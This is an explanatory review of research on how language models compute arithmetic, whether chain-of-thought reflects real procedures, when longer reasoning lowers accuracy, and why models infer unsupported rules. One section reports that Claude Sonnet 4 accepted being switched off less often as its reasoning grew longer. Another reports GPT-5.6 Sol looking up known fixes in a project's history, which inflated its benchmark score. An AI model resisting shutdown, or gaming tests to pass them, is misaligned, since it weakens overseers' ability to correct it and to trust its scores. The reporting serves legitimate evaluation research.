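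The value is 1 for the last digit of the product given the last digits of both factors, and about 0.79 for the first digit given both first digits. A model can therefore learn to predict the first and last digits of a product without doing the multiplication, and the models got such features right far more often than the whole answer.

The fine-tuned GPT-3 did not always get its answers from the steps it wrote. When it multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size missing from its step-by-step training, 82.3% of its correct answers came after steps that contained at least one error.

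Dziri and colleagues also found that fragments of the model's working appeared in the training data more often when the final answer was correct. Part of this difference follows from how they defined the fragments, which come from the working that the model wrote. The training examples contain only correct working, so a fragment with a mistake in it can hardly match any of them. The fine-tuning result is stronger evidence, because the researchers chose the training data and could see where the ability stopped. But they had no access to the model's internal activity, so fragment matching remains an inference about how GPT-3 reached its answers.

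Later models have gone well beyond these limits. In *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models* (2025), o1 answered ten five-digit multiplications correctly in all three runs. There are 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, so it is very unlikely to have memorised the products. Not all reasoning models do this well. On the same test, DeepSeek-R1 got only 4 of its 30 attempts right, while DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, got 28. In the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024), the computer scientist Yuntian Deng said that o1 struggles with numbers of more than nine digits, and GPT-4o with numbers of more than four. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that frontier models stay above 50% up to eight digits and that every model it tested fails at fifteen.

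A model that fails at fifteen-digit multiplication may still have learned the procedure, because small slips in a long calculation would make the answer wrong. Success is also compatible with relying on stored fragments, since long multiplication only requires combining single-digit products, which people learn by heart. In 2023, GPT-3 could not reliably combine its fragments on problems of an unfamiliar size, though stronger models now can, within limits.

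### Rough size and exact last digit

Only a look inside the model can show how it gets from 36 + 59 to 95. Researchers at Anthropic traced this sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 with a method called circuit tracing. The method replaces parts of the network with components that are easier to interpret and follows how these influence each other. The school method would add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1. The researchers found two parallel paths instead:

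1. One path represents the two numbers only roughly and puts their sum at around 92.
2. The other path represents only the last digits, 6 and 9. Something like a stored addition table supplies the fact that such a sum ends in 5.
3. The results combine. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Neither path is enough on its own, since many sums are close to 92 and one sum in ten ends in 5. Together they give the exact answer if the rough estimate is within 5 of the true sum. If the estimate were 89, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the model's answer would be ten too low. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described carrying the 1, which is the textbook method and not the computation they had traced.

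In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues described a similar arrangement in open models, which they called a "bag of heuristics". Many individual neurons responded to simple patterns, such as a result that falls within a certain range. Switching off the neurons relevant to a problem lowered accuracy on it, which is causal evidence that the models relied on them.

*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) summarises a 2024 study by Tianyi Zhou and others, which found that in GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and Phi-2 one kind of component estimated the size of an answer and another handled remainders, such as the last digit. It also describes Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that models represent numbers on a helix. The helix can hold both kinds of information because its height keeps rising with the number while its angle repeats, as last digits do. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the helix plays a causal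 part in addition.

Bolton and colleagues then looked for traces of such a system in the mistakes of five small models on 16,991 multiplications. When Qwen3.5-2B was wrong, it was off by only 1.1% on average. In the 3,542 cases where its tens digit was wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time. Chance would give about 44%, since four of the nine possible wrong digits are odd or even like the correct one. The model seemed to track whether the digit was odd or even more reliably than the digit itself.

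The pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent from the Llama and Gemma models, which also got far fewer products right. Bolton and colleagues examined only the outputs, so their account of what happens inside Qwen is still a hypothesis. The causal evidence comes from short sums, where combining heuristics usually works. The heuristics also produce the right answers, so they are not a defect in themselves.

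### Chains of thought that copy their training data

If a model's written steps followed rules, a model that had learned two operations separately should be able to combine them in a new way. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models from scratch, which gave full control over what they had seen. The models had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters and worked on short strings of letters. One operation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer.

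In one test, the training data contained the letter operation twice in a row and both mixed orders, but never the position operation twice in a row. The whole chain was right 100% of the time on the combinations seen in training and 0.01% of the time on the missing one. For the missing combination, the written steps were all correct, but almost every final answer was wrong.

The opposite happened when Zhao and colleagues trained a model on one mixed order and tested it on the other. The model got every final answer right but every set of steps wrong. Both orders give the same result (APPLE becomes CCYRN either way), so a model that copied the order from its training would still reach the right answer. In both cases, as in GPT-3's multiplication, either the steps or the answer could be right while the other was wrong.

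Length and format had similar effects. A model trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or remove letters in its working to match the length it was trained on. Models trained on problems with a certain number of steps failed on problems with more or fewer. Inserting, deleting or replacing tokens in the question also lowered accuracy. Insertions lowered it most, and changes to the letters or the named operations lowered it more than changes to the surrounding instructions.

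Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning works on problems close to the training data and is otherwise a "brittle mirage". They support this with a limit on the error a model can make on new problems:

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

R_test is the expected error on new problems, and R_train is the average error on the n training examples. B is the largest possible error on one problem. The limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Δ measures how much the new problems differ from the training data, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap.

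The formula adds little to the argument. It sets an upper limit on the error, so a large Δ allows failure but doesn't predict it. When the test consists entirely of a combination that never occurs in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is above 2B, even though the error can never exceed B. The argument therefore depends on the experiments, which are causal evidence for the models they cover because the training data was what changed.

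How far these results carry over to large models is much less certain. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B on the same kind of problem, which these models had previously answered at random, and found similar trends, so small model size alone is less likely to explain the results. But fine-tuning on a handful of letter operations does little to reward learning a general method for combining them. Large models train on a vast range of tasks, which may reward such a method. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how far a question departs from the undisclosed training data of commercial models.

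The models trained from scratch failed on unseen combinations, but they learned a new one quickly when examples of it made up only about 0.015% of the training data. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relies on similar examples. It could equally mean that the model had already learned most of what it needed.

The cipher tests on o1-preview offer a rough comparison with a large model. When the hidden sentence was ordinary, o1-preview decoded the rare shift of 12 about as well as the common shift of 13. The small models could not handle this sort of change, although o1-preview may have been trained on rare shifts. When the sentence was unlikely, o1-preview did worse with the rare shift, so familiarity still affected it, but the drop was far smaller than the fall from 100% to 0.01%.

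### Working out intermediate steps without writing them

The strongest evidence against pure association comes from models that compute a necessary intermediate result internally. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced how it produced the answer. They found some direct association of "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin", but also a path on which the model first represented Texas and then its capital. When they replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento, so the intermediate step helped to produce the answer.

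Multiplication is a second case. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes experiments in which a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reached less than 1% accuracy with standard training. A model trained by *implicit chain of thought* reached 100%. In this method, the training examples first include written steps, which the trainers gradually remove until the model answers directly.

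*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) analysed the inner workings of a model that had learned to multiply. The middle digits of a product depend on many digits of both factors, and the model had learned to compute those dependencies. Since transformers can represent the calculation, the study attributes their usual failure to the standard training method, which does not encourage them to learn it. Quanta Magazine describes a comparable result for addition by Tom Goldstein and colleagues. A model trained on 20-digit numbers, with extra information about each digit's position, added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy. Without that information, a model's accuracy was about 3%.

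These are specially trained systems. For general-purpose models, *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compares answers given with little or no written reasoning to answers given with as much as the model allows. The scores are percentages of answers that were correct to 15 significant digits:

| Model | Addition, little or no reasoning | Addition, maximal reasoning | Multiplication, little or no reasoning | Multiplication, maximal reasoning |
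|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6 | 98.4 | 14.2 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6 | 92.4 | 20.2 | 63.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 91.0 | 20.6 | 42.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.2 | 84.0 | 13.6 | 27.8 |

With little room to write, the models could usually add but rarely multiply. With more room, GPT-5 became almost perfect at multiplication, which suggests that its chain of thought does more than imitate the look of a calculation. Gemini 2.5 Pro still got more than half of the products wrong, so room to write does not guarantee that a model will carry out the procedure.

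Models have since become able to do more without writing out intermediate steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-397B, given ten solved examples and answering immediately, got 90.6% of four-digit multiplications right. Three years earlier, GPT-4 scored 4% on multiplications of that size. But Qwen3.5-397B scored close to zero on problems with five to seven nested operations. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the newer model has learned a procedure or has better heuristics.

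A plausible explanation for the failure on nested operations is that each operation needs the result of the one before, but a network has a fixed number of layers to work through before it produces a token. Binghui Peng and colleagues proved that some problems of this general kind are beyond any transformer of a given size that answers directly. Writing out steps relaxes this limit because each token the model writes becomes input for another pass through the network. Haotian Ye and colleagues proved that a chain of thought extends what transformers can compute, but Ye cautioned in Quanta Magazine that the proof concerns what is possible in principle, and that what a model does with the extra steps depends on its training.

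## Does longer free-form reasoning make answers worse?

Longer reasoning lowers accuracy for some models on some tasks, but in other cases it helps or makes no difference. Many reported declines are hard to interpret, because confusion may cause both the long answer and the error.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) is the most comprehensive study of this question. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, which the study measured by the number of reasoning tokens the model wrote. The study tested nine reasoning models from 2025 on tasks designed to find cases where accuracy falls as models write more reasoning tokens.

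### Requested length and natural length

Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the first, which they call controlled overthinking, they asked for a set amount of reasoning. They prompted Claude and the open-weight models with a budget of between 0 and 16,384 tokens, a phrase such as "think harder" or "ultrathink", and an instruction to use every token. For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings. They averaged all the answers at each requested budget. The models followed the budgets only loosely, but larger budgets produced longer reasoning.

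The second way, natural overthinking, let the model decide how long to reason. Each model answered each question five times, with no mention of a budget. The researchers ranked each question's five answers by length, then compared accuracy across the shortest answers, the second shortest, and so on. Each question has one answer in every rank, so hard questions cannot be overrepresented among the long answers.

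### Counting two objects

The simplest task is to count two objects mentioned in the prompt, so the answer is always 2. One to five distractors come between the objects and the question. In an example from Gema and colleagues, someone has an apple and an orange, and the distractor is a friend's claim, in a riddle, that there is a 61% probability they are a Red Delicious and a Navel.

With little or no reasoning, the models were almost always right. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer, in both set-ups. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell the most, from 70% to 30% with five distractors, but only in the natural set-up. OpenAI's o3 stayed stable when asked for more reasoning and declined slightly in the natural set-up, though it also wrote much less than the other two. When the distractors were snippets of Python code, asking for more reasoning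 lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy to about 80% and raised o3's.

One question involved a board game and a video game, a 13% chance that they were imported, and a friend who doubted that there were more than 38 games in total. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 answered 2. With the largest reasoning budget, it reached 2 more than once but kept returning to the percentages because they seemed too precise to be irrelevant, and it finally doubled 13 and answered 26. This is drift, as in the lease example. No reading of the question leads to 26, although the question is odd enough that it might excuse some hesitation, because a friend's guess at the total suggests that the total is unknown.

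The effect depended heavily on the type of distractor. Remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment lowered accuracy by about 2 points at most. Accuracy did not decline on GSM-IC, an older test that adds easy irrelevant sentences to school problems. The harmful distractors resembled mathematics or programming problems. Reasoning models train heavily on such problems, so these distractors may have prompted them to look for something to solve.

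A variant with famous paradoxes supports this explanation. One question gives the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, as in the birthday paradox, and asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. The models often remarked on the resemblance and began working on the paradox, much as other models gave the familiar answer to the altered ant puzzle. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 got worse as they reasoned for longer, but adding distractors tended to raise accuracy, most of all for o3. Gema and colleagues suggest that the extra text made the paradox harder to recognise, so the models answered the actual question.

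### Predicting grades

The next task uses real data. Each prompt gives a student's stress level, gender, and daily hours of study, sleep, exercise and other activities, and asks for the student's grade on a scale from 0 to 10. Gema and colleagues scored 500 predictions by root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error. Study hours correlate with the true grades at 0.73, while several other features correlate weakly or not at all.

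As Claude Opus 4's requested reasoning budget grew, its predictions of students' grades followed study hours less closely and sleep and stress more closely. One student studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4 and exercised for 9. The student's actual grade was 7.3. The model predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with 16,384. The longer reasoning chains focused on how tired such a student must be.

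The model relied on an approximate association, that tired students do worse, which does not hold in this dataset. The assumption is reasonable and nothing in the prompt contradicts it. As the model reasoned further, it gave the association more weight without testing it. But only four of the nine models clearly got worse with larger reasoning budgets, and Qwen3-32B improved.

The decline almost disappeared when the prompt included 8 or 16 example students with their grades. All the models became more accurate, and only o3-mini still got worse with longer reasoning. The examples gave the models evidence to reason from, and the models looked for the most similar students.

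However, examples helped only if they fitted the case. The researchers also built a version of the data in which more study hours went with higher grades overall but lower grades within each group of students. The typical error was 0.2 to 0.25 of a grade point with examples from the right group and 1.2 to 1.5 with examples from another group. Longer reasoning did not change the larger error.

### Logic grids

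In a logic-grid puzzle, or zebra puzzle, each person in a row has a different hobby, sport, favourite flower and so on, and the solver combines dozens of clues to work out who has what. Gema and colleagues used 200 of these puzzles and estimated that solving the largest directly takes about 6,400 tokens, well within the models' limits.

In the natural set-up, all nine models did worse in their longer answers. For one puzzle with eight people, the shortest answer, at 6,205 tokens, was right, and the longest, at 21,774 tokens, was wrong. In the longest answer, the model tried one arrangement after another and began treating a link as uncertain even though it followed directly from two of the clues.

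When the researchers requested more reasoning, the pattern changed. Accuracy rose for all three Claude models and for o3-mini, although the two Claude 4 models dipped along the way, and the other five showed no clear trend. (The paper is inconsistent about DeepSeek-R1, which it describes as declining sharply in one passage and as noisy in the summary table.)

### Questions about being switched off

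Gema and colleagues also asked the models 953 questions about self-preservation, such as whether they would mind being turned off. As the requested budget grew, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed between 71% and 72% for DeepSeek-R1.

Claude Sonnet 4's longer answers were more introspective and often included doubts about whether the stated preference was real. This is evidence that longer reasoning can change what a model states about itself. The result has no bearing on accuracy, because questions about a model's preferences have no known correct answer. The change still matters for safety testing because a test with short reasoning would have missed it. Most results on the 14 other safety tests were flat or noisy.

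### Symptom or cause?

The results differ greatly between the two set-ups. The table shows how many of the nine models got clearly worse or clearly better with longer reasoning. Under the paper's criterion, a change is clear if accuracy moves by more than 2 points, or the error on grades by more than 0.05, and the confidence intervals do not overlap.

| Task | Requested: worse | Requested: better | Natural: worse | Natural: better |
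|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractors | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Counting, Python distractors | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Grades, no examples | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Grades, with examples | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Logic grids | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

With requested budgets, 11 of the 45 combinations of model and task got worse and 11 got better. With natural lengths, 21 got worse and none got better.

Confusion could make longer answers less accurate on average even if length itself did no harm. Suppose a model usually solves a puzzle in a short answer, and these answers are right 90% of the time. In one run out of five it gets stuck, writes far more and is right only 30% of the time. The longest of five answers comes from a stuck run about two-thirds of the time, so the longest answers are right about 50% of the time and the shortest about 90%. Stopping the stuck runs early would not make them more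 accurate. Ranking answers by length within each question controls for differences between questions but not for whether the model got stuck on a particular run.

The logic-grid results fit this account well. The Claude models' longest natural answers were their worst, but the same models did better on the same puzzles when told to reason for longer. Gema and colleagues instead suggest that models without a stated budget are more prone to unfocused exploration, which a budget may restrain. That is possible, but the natural set-up cannot distinguish the two explanations.

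Requested budgets give better evidence of cause because the researchers choose the budget, so a run that goes wrong and grows longer stays in its assigned group. When Claude Opus 4 loses 10 to 15 points on counting, something about the request is responsible, but it may not be the length. Telling the model to use every token could imply that the question is harder than it looks, and the zero-budget prompt differs in more than length because it tells the model not to think.

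A third set-up partly addresses this by telling models that they need not use the whole budget. The Claude models still did worse with longer reasoning on the counting task with mathematical distractors, but Claude Opus 4's decline with Python distractors was smaller, so the strict wording explains only part of the effect. The wording also affected o3-mini, which improved on logic grids under the strict instruction and got worse under the softer one.

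The method also complicates comparisons between companies. Gema and colleagues conclude that Claude models are easily distracted and that OpenAI's models resist distractors. But the Claude models were given a token budget in the prompt, while OpenAI's had a built-in setting. In the natural set-up, which treats all the models alike, the difference mostly persists for the counting task with mathematical distractors, although o4-mini's performance also declined.

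Other benchmarks showed little or no decline. Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 stayed accurate on three sets of school arithmetic problems at every requested budget, but they wrote fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens, so this is little evidence about very long chains. The same models mostly held steady or improved on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a collection of problems on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones.

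Reasoning length may matter little on easy problems. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that accuracy varied with length mainly on questions that a model solved some of the time. On those questions, accuracy peaked at lengths near or slightly below the average for correct answers.

### Forcing, stopping and editing the reasoning

In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), researchers intervened by repeatedly making a model continue its reasoning. Accuracy rose at first, then fell from 87.3% to 70.3% as the average length went from about 1,100 to 15,980 tokens. The model's confusion cannot explain this decline, because the researchers imposed the extra length. But a model forced to continue past the point where it would have stopped is in an unusual position, and may start to doubt a sound answer simply because it has nothing else left to do.

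Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, used a similar method on 60 competition problems and found a much smaller decline. The accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. The paper also reports that beyond 12,000 tokens, 79 answers changed from right to wrong and only 24 from wrong to right. That would be a net loss of 55 correct answers, which is more than the model had right at 12,000 tokens and far more than a 0.9-point drop allows, so the count is not reliable.

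If length were the main cause of error, stopping sooner should help. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) interrupted each chain of reasoning after every step and made the model answer. They call it harmful overthinking when a model has the right answer at some step but ends with a wrong one. Qwen3 scored 58.3% on the 2025 AIME when it reasoned to the end, but would have scored 91.7% if it had always stopped at its first correct answer.

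That second figure is an upper limit that no real system could reach, because choosing the stopping point requires knowing the answer. It also counts lucky guesses, since a model interrupted a hundred times during a multiple-choice question will often give the right letter at least once. Caldarella and colleagues reply that harmful overthinking was more common on questions with open answers, where lucky guesses are rarer. This is a fair point, although the two kinds of question may differ in other ways.

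They also tested a rule that doesn't need the answer key and stops a chain once its answer has stayed the same for several steps. On models that reason about images, stopping after five unchanged steps halved the length of the chains but lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. The share of chains that found and then lost the right answer rose from 10.1% to 18.4%, evidently because stopping early cut off corrections as well as mistakes.

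Another model classified the errors in 4,842 of the harmful chains. Most were misreadings of the image or faulty logic, and arithmetic errors were never the largest group. In one case, a model correctly counted six missing bricks but changed its answer to five after misreading one side of the wall.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, offer the best evidence on why some long chains go wrong. They collected 16 chains per question from each of ten models. For the same question, shorter chains were usually more accurate, which is the natural pattern again. They then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet map each chain as a network of steps and mark the abandoned attempts. The *failed-step fraction* is the share of steps in those attempts, so a chain with 5 of its 20 steps in abandoned attempts has a fraction of 0.25. In all ten models, this fraction predicted errors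 more consistently than length did.

Feng and colleagues next removed the abandoned attempts from chains that had ended in a wrong answer, and accuracy rose substantially. They infer that a failed attempt continues to influence a model after the model has moved on to another approach, which is plausible because the abandoned text remains in its input. Removing the attempts also shortens the chain, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of content from that of length, but the content of the extra text seems to matter more than the amount.

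Long chains can also be harmless. According to *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 93.3% at its best chain length to 44.4% in the longest tenth of its chains. Qwen3-30B-Thinking still scored 84.4% in its longest tenth, a few points below its peak. DeepSeek-R1's fall is weak evidence of harm because the comparison pools easy and hard problems. The Qwen result is more informative because the model's extra text was mostly checking and rewording that wasted tokens without introducing errors.

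### Effort settings on models from 2026

Many newer models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason, so researchers can vary the length of a model's reasoning without ordering it to use every token. No 2026 study discussed here repeats the tasks of Gema and colleagues, so it is unclear whether current models would still miscount two pieces of fruit. Several studies compare effort levels on the same questions, with mixed results.

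Some gains are very large. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 15 mazes without reasoning, 92 at low effort and 96 at medium. But the Claude models solved only between 2 and 6 with or without reasoning, and the Sonnet model dropped from 6 to 2 when it reasoned. Most of the nine models in *CL-bench* (2026) also learned better from material in the prompt when they reasoned more. As with the nonsense text in *The Illusion of Robustness*, the first increase in effort often helps far more than later ones.

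Other results go the opposite way:

- *CaveBench* (2026) tests reasoning about physical mechanisms from images. On the same 200 questions, high effort raised Sol's score from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. Its explanation is that more effort may draw in more details of an image without ensuring that the model interprets them correctly.
- In *PerspectiveGap* (2026), models write instructions for a team of AI agents and have to leave out irrelevant material. GPT-5.5 scored 53.3% at low effort, 63.3% at medium and 53.3% at high. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did best at medium effort, and the rate at which it let distractors into the instructions rose from 23.3% to 40.0% between low and high.

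The *PerspectiveGap* result comes closest to a replication, because a recent model included more irrelevant material when it reasoned more. This is consistent with Lee, Jo and colleagues' finding that distractors resembling the question are associated with longer reasoning and lower accuracy. However, the *PerspectiveGap* result is based on only 30 scenarios, so GPT-5.5's 10-point drop is a difference of three scenarios.

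More reasoning effort can raise accuracy while lowering consistency. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 very long chains of statements about who stands in front of or behind whom, each in two equivalent wordings. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased accuracy from 64.5% to 94.0% on the original wording, but only from 53.0% to 65.0% on the other. Consistency between the two wordings therefore fell from 82.5% to 67.0%.

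*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, covering eight models on mathematics, science, software engineering and work in a computer terminal. At higher effort, models often solved more tasks overall but failed some they had solved at lower effort. On the 89 terminal tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at extra-high effort, gaining five tasks but losing eight.

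Extra reasoning may not have caused losses like these, because each model attempted each terminal task only once per effort level. When Sun and colleagues ran four attempts per task on a separate benchmark, models lost tasks at about the rate expected from chance.

Some of the gains are doubtful too. In the original version of the software engineering test, the correct fix was sometimes visible in the project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. With the history removed and internet access restricted, its score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Anyone looking only at the original scores would have attributed some of the gain from looking up fixes to better reasoning.

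The type of distractor and the way researchers vary length therefore each explain only part of the disagreement. Sol and Gemini answered the same questions under the same change of effort, but their results moved in opposite directions. Training probably explains some of the remaining difference. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), a model that answers questions about sound did much worse when it reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded the quality of its reasoning process, longer reasoning improved its results.

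Sun and colleagues found that starting at the lowest effort level and raising it only after a check shows that the answer is wrong matched or beat the highest setting for every model and benchmark they tested. This approach needs a reliable check, such as the tests for a programming task. In the lease example, the user would have to count the days.

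## Why do models infer rules that the examples do not support?

Induction, or inferring a general rule from particular cases, is error-prone because many rules fit any short list of examples. Models seem to pick a feature that merely accompanies the deciding one, as with the loan applications dated on a Monday, and fail to check the resulting rule against examples they have already seen. Several reasoning models from 2024 and 2025 made more of these mistakes than models that answered directly, though it is unclear whether the written reasoning caused them.

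### Four games with hidden rules

Most of the detailed evidence comes from *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), whose preprint was titled *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*. The researchers showed eight models records of play from modified versions of chess, Texas Hold'em poker, a dice game and blackjack, and asked for the rules. Some rules were ordinary, such as three of a kind beating two pairs. Others were special rules they had invented. In poker, for example, a hand of five consecutive primes (2, 3, 5, 7 and a jack, which counts as 11) beats any three of a kind.

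After reasoning about such hands for more than two and a half minutes, OpenAI's o3 concluded that the hand with more distinct ranks wins. A hand of five different primes has five distinct ranks and three of a kind has fewer, so this rule picks the right winner whenever the two meet. But under this rule, any five unmatched cards would also beat three of a kind. GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, suggested a pattern "likely based on prime numbers".

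In chess, each game had eight kinds of piece. Four followed ordinary rules and four followed special ones, chosen from six rules of each type. The researchers used all 225 combinations, so each rule appeared in 150 games. Every piece moved at least three times.

In a sample record from Jin and colleagues' slides, one black piece goes from n1 to k0, then to n2, then to n4, where letters mark columns and numbers mark rows. It moves three squares left and one down, then three right and two up, then two up. All three moves fit one of the special rules, under which a piece moves three squares in one direction and then one down, but they seem unrelated until one removes the step down. They are then three squares left, three diagonally and three up. The solver also has to work out which moves belong to the same piece, because the list of moves gives only squares.

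### Ordinary rules and special rules

Most models identified the ordinary rules more than 90% of the time. All of them did worse on the special rules, and the reasoning models did worst. For the chess rule "any number of squares in a straight line, then exactly two vertically", Jin and colleagues report that non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55–65% while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%. The appendix has somewhat different figures, with DeepSeek-V3 at 48% and DeepSeek-R1 at 34%. It also has results for two further reasoning models, o1 and a newer version of R1. The percentages for the six special chess rules are:

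| Model | Straight, then two vertical | Diagonal, then two at right angles | Three, then one down | Jump to mirror square | Swap places | Straight, then one diagonal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57 | 35 | 28 | 68 | 18 | 42 | 41 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 19 | 19 | 8 | 30 | 13 | 12 | 17 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 21 | 18 | 5 | 35 | 13 | 11 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48 | 48 | 14 | 46 | 8 | 19 | 31 |
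| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 (reasoning) | 34 | 13 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 (reasoning) | 38 | 17 | 8 | 18 | 8 | 11 | 17 |

With 150 games per rule, the standard error of each score is at most about 4 points, so chance cannot explain the larger gaps.

Most of the special rules combine two movements, and the record shows only where the piece ends up, so the solver has to reconstruct the square in between. This is probably a bigger source of difficulty than unfamiliarity. No standard chess piece always moves exactly two squares diagonally, yet o3 identified that ordinary rule 96% of the time.

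The four original pairs of models are poorly matched. The paper lists its DeepSeek-R1 as a 32-billion-parameter version, far smaller than DeepSeek-V3. Grok-2's reasoning counterpart was Grok-3-Mini, a small model from the next generation. The comparisons of GPT-4o with o1 and of DeepSeek-V3 with the May version of R1 are fairer, and the reasoning models still trailed by 24 and 14 points on average. But the models in these pairs also differ in their training, so even these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

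Jin and colleagues ran a cleaner test, giving GPT-4o the same games with and without a chain of thought. Its average on the special chess rules barely changed, from 41% to 42%. However, their prompt told the model to think step by step, extract the rule and then explain its reasoning. If GPT-4o followed that order, it wrote its explanation too late to affect the answer, as in the control that Wei and colleagues ran.

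Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, also found evidence that chain-of-thought prompting can hurt performance when a model has to infer a pattern from examples in its input, contrary to the common view that such prompting improves reasoning. This makes it more plausible that writing out steps contributes to the gap in the chess results, though it does not show how much.

### Three ways to get a rule wrong

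Jin and colleagues classified the errors in the chains of thought of three reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Grok-3-Mini. They call the three most common kinds "math overuse", "overgeneralization" and "hallucinated rules". Two rarer kinds are decomposition errors, where the model asks itself the wrong questions, and summary errors, where it misstates a conclusion it had reached correctly. Adding up the counts for the three models gives:

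| Game | Errors | Misused arithmetic | Overgeneralisation | Invented rule | Decomposition | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 3,659 | 50.2% | 24.4% | 16.0% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Texas Hold'em | 445 | 47.4% | 15.5% | 19.1% | 12.1% | 5.8% |
| Dice | 151 | 57.6% | 17.2% | 14.6% | 6.0% | 4.6% |
| Blackjack | 191 | 46.6% | 20.9% | 19.9% | 7.9% | 4.7% |

The published examples all come from chess:

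- **Misused arithmetic.** The true rule was a straight line followed by two squares vertically. The model noted displacements of (2, 8) and (2, 11), in which the constant 2 is the clue. It then computed the straight-line distance of another move, about 7.28, and concluded that the piece can reach any square within a distance of about 8.
- **Overgeneralisation.** The true rule was three squares in one direction, then one down. The model looked at a move from g4 to f7, which is one column left and three rows up, and called it a diagonal move of three squares. It concluded that the piece moves three or four squares in any direction.
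- **Invented rule.** The true rule was a straight line followed by one diagonal square. The model proposed a "flexible angular trajectory" whose total displacement comes close to a straight path, although nothing in the record suggests such a thing.
- **Decomposition.** The model looked for prime numbers in the coordinates and decided that the column and row of the destination must add up to a prime. The move it was examining ended on e4, and 5 + 4 is 9.

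In three of these cases, the final rule fails on a move that the model had just examined. The displacement (2, 11) is a distance of about 11.2, well beyond 8. The move from g4 to f7 does not go three or four squares in a single direction, and 9 is not prime. Checking that one move would have eliminated each rule, so the models failed to test their rules as much as they failed to think of better ones. These rules also fit the definition of spurious generalisation more closely than o3's poker rule, which at least worked on the prime hands.

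The label "math overuse" is less clear than the examples suggest. Jin and colleagues define it as applying arithmetic to symbols such as card suits and chess pieces. But solving the chess task requires subtracting coordinates, and several special rules are numerical. One dice rule depends on whether the total is prime, and a blackjack rule on whether the middle value is the average of the other two. Dice has the highest share of arithmetic errors, and it is also the game that most clearly needs arithmetic. Models may therefore usually be choosing the wrong calculation rather than calculating when they don't need to.

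The counts should also be treated with caution. DeepSeek-R1's chess scores imply about 817 wrong rules, yet the table lists 1,109 errors for it, so some chains probably count more than once. Two annotators agreed on 90 of 100 sampled cases, but that check covered only the three broad classes (decomposition, solving and summary). The three most common kinds of error all belong to the solving class, so there is no published measure of agreement on how errors were divided among them. The examples also contain slips. The move from g4 to f7 does not fit the true rule either, at least when the coordinates are read as in the other examples.

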